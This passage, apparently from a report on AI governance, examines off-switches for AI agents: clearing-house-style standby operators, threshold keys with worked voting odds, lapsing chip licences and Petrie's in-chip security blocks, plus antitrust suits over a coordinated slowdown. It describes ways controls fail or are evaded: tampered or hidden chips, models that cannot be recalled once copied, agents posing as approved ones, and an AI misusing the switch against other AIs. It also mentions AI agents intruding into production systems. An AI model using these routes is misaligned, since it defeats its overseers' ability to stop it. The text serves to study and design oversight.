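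These reserves are meant to cover losses from members' failures. If a cyberattack or a software fault causes the loss, the clearing house generally can't use its members' money and may go bankrupt. For a platform that clears trades between AI agents, such losses could be a greater danger than a member's failure, since an attacker who controlled the platform could affect every agent on it. The platform would need its own standby operator.

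Backups can fail together too. LCH borrowed six traders from its members, but Sourbes points out in *CCPs confront the difficult maths of default management* that more clearing houses now share the same member banks. If one bank's failure hit several clearing houses on the same day, they would all ask for the same few experts. Standby operators for agents could have a similar weakness if they all rented the same model. When Anthropic withdrew Fable in June 2026, an operator that relied on it would have stopped along with its customers.

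### Whether rivals would trust it

LCH needed Lehman's competitors to hedge Lehman's swaps and then buy them. A trader who told colleagues what LCH was about to hedge could have helped them buy first and charge LCH more. The rota kept banks from volunteering their traders for a particular default, and confidentiality rules and competing bids made abuse harder. But only people with experience in the same market have the skill to manage such a portfolio.

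The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's (CME's) handling of Lehman's positions was more disputed. On 14 September 2008, CME showed Lehman's own positions to six firms and asked for bids, although Lehman had met its margin requirements there. Four days later it transferred the positions to three firms, and Lehman's brokerage lost more than $1.2 billion. Fleming and Sarkar explain that many of the positions had been hedges for swaps that ended when Lehman's parent filed for bankruptcy. Buyers were taking on only one side of a hedged portfolio and demanded a high price for the risk, so the loss is weak evidence of unfair treatment.

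Any such sale still involves a conflict of interest. A clearing house is safe once the margin covers its loss, and any margin left over belongs to the failed member, so the clearing house has more reason to sell quickly than to get the best price. A marketplace could limit this conflict by hiding the failed firm's name from bidders and showing the firm's owner all the bids afterwards.

Nominet also runs more than 70 top-level domains as a business. An emergency operator with such a business might be slow to give back a profitable domain, though nobody had much reason to want .wed. Rules could bar the emergency operator from buying the system it runs, or at least from helping to choose the buyer.

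Firms A and B can probably find a platform or an accountant that both will accept, especially if they choose before either knows which of them will need help. Rival states may not be able to, because a state that handed its agents' controls to a foreign operator would also have to trust that operator's government. It might prefer a switch that no one could use without its consent.

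## Off-switches that rivals hold jointly

If rival states won't hand their agents' controls to an outsider, they could hold them jointly through a threshold key, which works only when at least *k* of its *n* holders agree. With five holders and a threshold of three, no state acting alone could stop the others' agents or prevent a stop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares such proposals to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons.

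### How a threshold key works

The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A threshold key divides the private key into shares. A standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses the fact that it takes three points to determine a parabola.

Suppose the private key is the number 7 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as

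*f*(*x*) = 7 + 2*x* + *x*².

The five holders receive *f*(1) to *f*(5), which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. The first three can combine their shares to recover the key, 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two holders can't recover it, because for any number they guess, some parabola passes through their two points and crosses the vertical axis at that number. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of remainder arithmetic, so that two holders learn nothing about the key from their shares.

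Whoever recovers the key this way could keep it and act alone next time. Threshold signatures avoid this:

1. Someone drafts an order that names the agents to stop and carries a serial number, so that nobody can reuse it.
2. Each holder examines the evidence. A holder that agrees uses its share to produce a partial signature.
3. Any three partial signatures combine into one complete signature, without anyone assembling the private key.
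4. The computers that run the agents check the signature and stop the agents.

The last step is the weakest because a holder that owns the computers can replace the program that checks signatures on them. This is one reason some proposals would build the check into the chips.

### How many holders should have to agree

Suppose five holders decide independently. Each orders a justified stop with probability 0.8 and an unjustified one with probability 0.05. For a justified stop that needs three of the five, the chances of exactly three, four and five agreeing add up to

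10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942.

The table gives the results for every threshold.

| Holders who must agree | Justified stops that happen | Unjustified stops that happen |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.97% | 22.6% |
| Two | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| Three | 94.2% | 0.12% |
| Four | 73.7% | 0.003% |
| All five | 32.8% | 0.00003% |

The best threshold depends on how common false alarms are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the holders consider 100 false alarms for every real emergency. Lowering the threshold from three to two would cause about 2.1 more unjustified stops per real emergency and reduce the chance of missing the emergency by 5.1 percentage points. That is worthwhile only if missing an emergency does more than about 42 times as much harm as an unjustified stop. Failing to stop an attack on a power grid might do that much harm, but failing to stop a dispute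 over machine parts probably wouldn't.

### Rivals don't decide independently

If three of the five holders are allies who always vote alike, they can order any stop by themselves, and nobody can order one without them. With a threshold of three, the group then does no better than a single holder, ordering 80 per cent of justified stops and 5 per cent of unjustified ones. The latter figure is more than 40 times the rate in the table.

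It also matters whose agents the order would stop. If the agents' owner is a holder, and it and an ally always refuse, the other three must all agree, which they do in only 51.2 per cent of justified cases. If two of those three are competitors who would profit from the stop and always sign, the remaining holder decides alone, so the order passes in 80 per cent of justified cases and 5 per cent of unjustified ones, as it would with a single holder.

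Holders can also make the same mistake without favouring anyone. If all five rely on one monitoring service, a forged alarm could mislead them all, and raising the threshold would help little.

If firms A and B held the only two keys, either each could stop the trade alone or each could veto a stop. If the platform held a third key and any two were enough, holders who decided independently would order 89.6 per cent of justified stops and 0.7 per cent of unjustified ones. But firm B wants the halt and firm A doesn't, so the platform would have the casting vote. The firms would still have some protection, because the platform couldn't halt the trade unless one of them agreed.

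### A licence that lapses unless holders renew it

A stop command works only if it is received. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, disconnected from the internet and in an unknown place. Petrie proposes a licence that expires unless someone renews it, like an agent's expiring permission but enforced by the chip. Chandra and colleagues would enforce their public vote similarly, by converting the result into a signed licence for a limited amount of computing, so the vote takes effect only if whoever holds the signing key respects it.

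If three of five holders must approve each licence renewal, three refusals cause a stop. If all five must approve, one refusal is enough. Requiring unanimity therefore lets any one holder end a licence, but in a system that stops agents on command, it makes a stop very hard to order. A state that asks for a veto should specify whether it wants to veto the stop or the renewal.

Losing contact with the holders also has opposite effects. Suppose each holder is unreachable one time in ten, regardless of what it would have decided.

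| | Justified stops that happen | Unjustified stops that happen |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five must order the stop | 86.2% | 0.09% |
| Three of five must renew the licence | 95.6% | 2.4% |

If a renewal request gets no reply, the licence lapses just as it would after a refusal. Each renewal has a 2.4 per cent chance of failing needlessly, so if the risk is independent from week to week, a weekly licence has about a 72 per cent chance of lapsing needlessly at least once a year. Owners can reduce this risk by applying early and trying again if a request fails. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

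However, long licences delay a shutdown, because chips can keep running until their licences expire. OpenAI's agents were active in Hugging Face's production systems for about two days. A three-day licence issued to their chips just before the intrusion would have outlasted the attack.

### An off-switch inside the chip

Petrie would place thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, among the ordinary circuits of an AI chip. Each block controls a simple but necessary function, such as directing data one way or another, and works as follows:

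1. When the chip powers on, the block has an allowance of zero operations.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that number. The owner can't reuse the licence, because the next number will be different.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and increases its allowance.
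5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block disables its function and the chip no longer calculates correctly.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100 chip. Ansari thinks 40,000 is barely enough once designers add defences against people who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. Blocks twice as large would still use only about 1 per cent.

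The allowance counts operations, so a licence meant for three days of full use lasts six days at half use. It also resets to zero when the chip powers on. A thief who unplugs a chip therefore cannot use it without a new licence, but a data centre that loses power must also license every chip again before resuming work.

Anyone who stole the authoriser's signing key could license any number of chips, so Petrie suggests making it a threshold key, which several independent parties would have to use together. Petrie leaves open who they should be, but mentions national regulators and countries that have joined an agreement.

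### What exists and what stays outside

Petrie's paper presents a design rather than a working chip. Ansari assessed 20 kinds of hardware control and rated chip off-switches as needing research and development, meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype. Joint cryptographic control of training runs got the lowest rating, "speculative". Nobody has settled how to choose the signatories, how to manage their keys or what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond.

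A wider proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use "Off Switch" to mean the technology, laws and institutions needed to halt dangerous AI development and use worldwide, possibly for decades. They want governments to build this capacity before they agree on whether to use it. Their paper is a list of research questions, and several concern joint control:

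- Which authority should control the switch, and what would the chain of command be?
- How should it balance false alarms against missed emergencies?
- How widely can capable models spread before a global halt becomes impossible?
- What is the smallest useful version, such as one that covers only the United States?

| Proposal | What exists | What it would stop | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
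| Petrie's chip off-switch | A design | Everything running on an unlicensed chip | Chips without the blocks, including all older ones |
| Joint control of training runs, as Ansari assesses it | A concept | New runs that lack the required signatures | Models already trained, and training on uncontrolled chips |
| Barnett and Scher's international off-switch | A research agenda | Dangerous development and use worldwide | Hidden chips, and models that have spread too widely |

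Existing controls are cruder. Ansari rates several as ready to use, including two that can deny people computing power: cloud companies can close a customer's account, and governments can restrict chip exports. Neither works on machines that owners already have on their premises. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 proposal for a worldwide pause, describes tamper-proof modules that could work on such machines, but notes that they are not yet available.

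Ansari cites estimates that chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. A project that started in January 2027 would therefore reach wide coverage in mid-2032 at the earliest.

Until then, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes, much of the world's computing power would stay outside any such system. The uncontrolled share would shrink as new chips replaced old ones. A study Petrie cites found that the computing power of Nvidia's chips in use was doubling every ten months. If that pace continued and every new chip had an off-switch, older chips would make up half of the total after ten months and about 6 per cent after 40.

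But the older chips would still work, and their total computing power would not fall until they wore out. This matters most for models that people have already copied, since running a model takes far less than training one. Ansari notes that nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it for download. A chip off-switch could limit how many agents run and how powerful new models become, but it couldn't guarantee that a particular agent had stopped.

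### Seizure, false alarms and cheating

Someone who seized an international off-switch could use it to disable a rival's economy. Barnett and Scher also worry that an AI system might use it to shut down other AI systems. A threshold key makes theft harder, because a thief needs several shares. It gives less protection against an attacker who only wants to cause a stop. With lapsing licences, that attacker can keep three of the five holders from renewing, without stealing anything. Longer licences and several renewal routes make this harder, but also delay a justified stop.

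States may object to the switch even if nobody steals it. Most advanced chips depend on a small number of countries, and Ansari expects importing states to resist giving those countries remote control over the chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with governments' consent, but it can't turn off a reactor from abroad. Sharing the keys among countries would partly address this objection, but three allies among five holders could act together, and nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

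False alarms would do less damage if the switch had levels, as Barnett and Scher suggest. For example, any two of five holders could order a 24-hour halt, but extending it would take four. Under the earlier assumptions, 99.3 per cent of justified halts would begin, and only 0.003 per cent of false alarms would cause a halt longer than a day. If nobody changed their mind, only 73.7 per cent of justified halts would continue beyond the first day, so the holders would need to use that day to gather evidence.

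A state might also cheat by tampering with its chips or keeping a secret stock of uncontrolled ones. If it expected its rival to do so, it would have more reason to act first. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a security processor for every device. The device would lock if the two processors disagreed, so neither bloc could rely on a secret back door in its own processor. But a fault in either processor would also stop the device.

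Aarne and Petrie also propose that inspectors examine about one finished device in every 1,000. If a state slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one. The chance would be 95 per cent with 3,000 altered devices and about 10 per cent with 100. Sampling therefore works better against a large secret training project than against the theft of a powerful model, since one altered device may be enough to copy it.

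Ansari considers it enough, when states attack their own chips, that the tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find later. Finding it months later may be good enough for a treaty on training, because training projects are long and other governments have time to respond. Such evidence is much less useful for stopping agents that can do damage within hours.

### Services that depend on the chips

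A chip off-switch would stop every job on the chip, including hospital or bank work unrelated to the emergency. Like any other halt, it would also leave dealings between agents unsettled.

Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular models or tasks, so that essential services could continue while others stopped. The chip would then have to identify what it was running, and a dangerous agent might try to pass as an approved one. Ansari describes a simpler proposal, in which a chip with an expired licence slows to 1 per cent of its normal performance. A hospital could perhaps keep a few urgent tasks running at that speed, but an attacker could also run a few tasks. Essential services would still need backups that don't depend on the same licence.

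### Why slowing development is a separate matter

Companies that want to share an off-switch also have to consider competition law. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to control how fast automated AI research develops. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the companies admit outside evaluators and coordinate checkpoints as their models became more capable. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the proposal the same day.

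Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which reduced the value of paid subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own, to regulation, or to companies asking for an exemption from antitrust law.

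Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman saw no need to wait for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies later sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors. By 16 November, a judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from an antitrust class action over AI (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

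Four non-profit groups sued in November to bar five companies from developing or releasing new models. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* notes that the groups aren't asking the court to shut down existing products.

Both lawsuits concern which models companies build next. As Perez points out, the September proposals don't settle how to stop a system that is already running. Two companies could agree to develop models more slowly and still have no way to halt each other's agents, or agree on an emergency halt without changing their research plans.

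An agreement to halt agents could still break competition law. If several parts sellers agreed to halt their agents whenever prices fell, they would be propping up prices, whatever they called the agreement. Companies could probably lower the legal risk by limiting the halt to specified incidents, keeping it short and letting an independent body decide when to use it. They should also avoid sharing prices or release plans. Firms A and B could more easily defend a halt that pauses only their own contract, because other buyers and sellers can keep trading.
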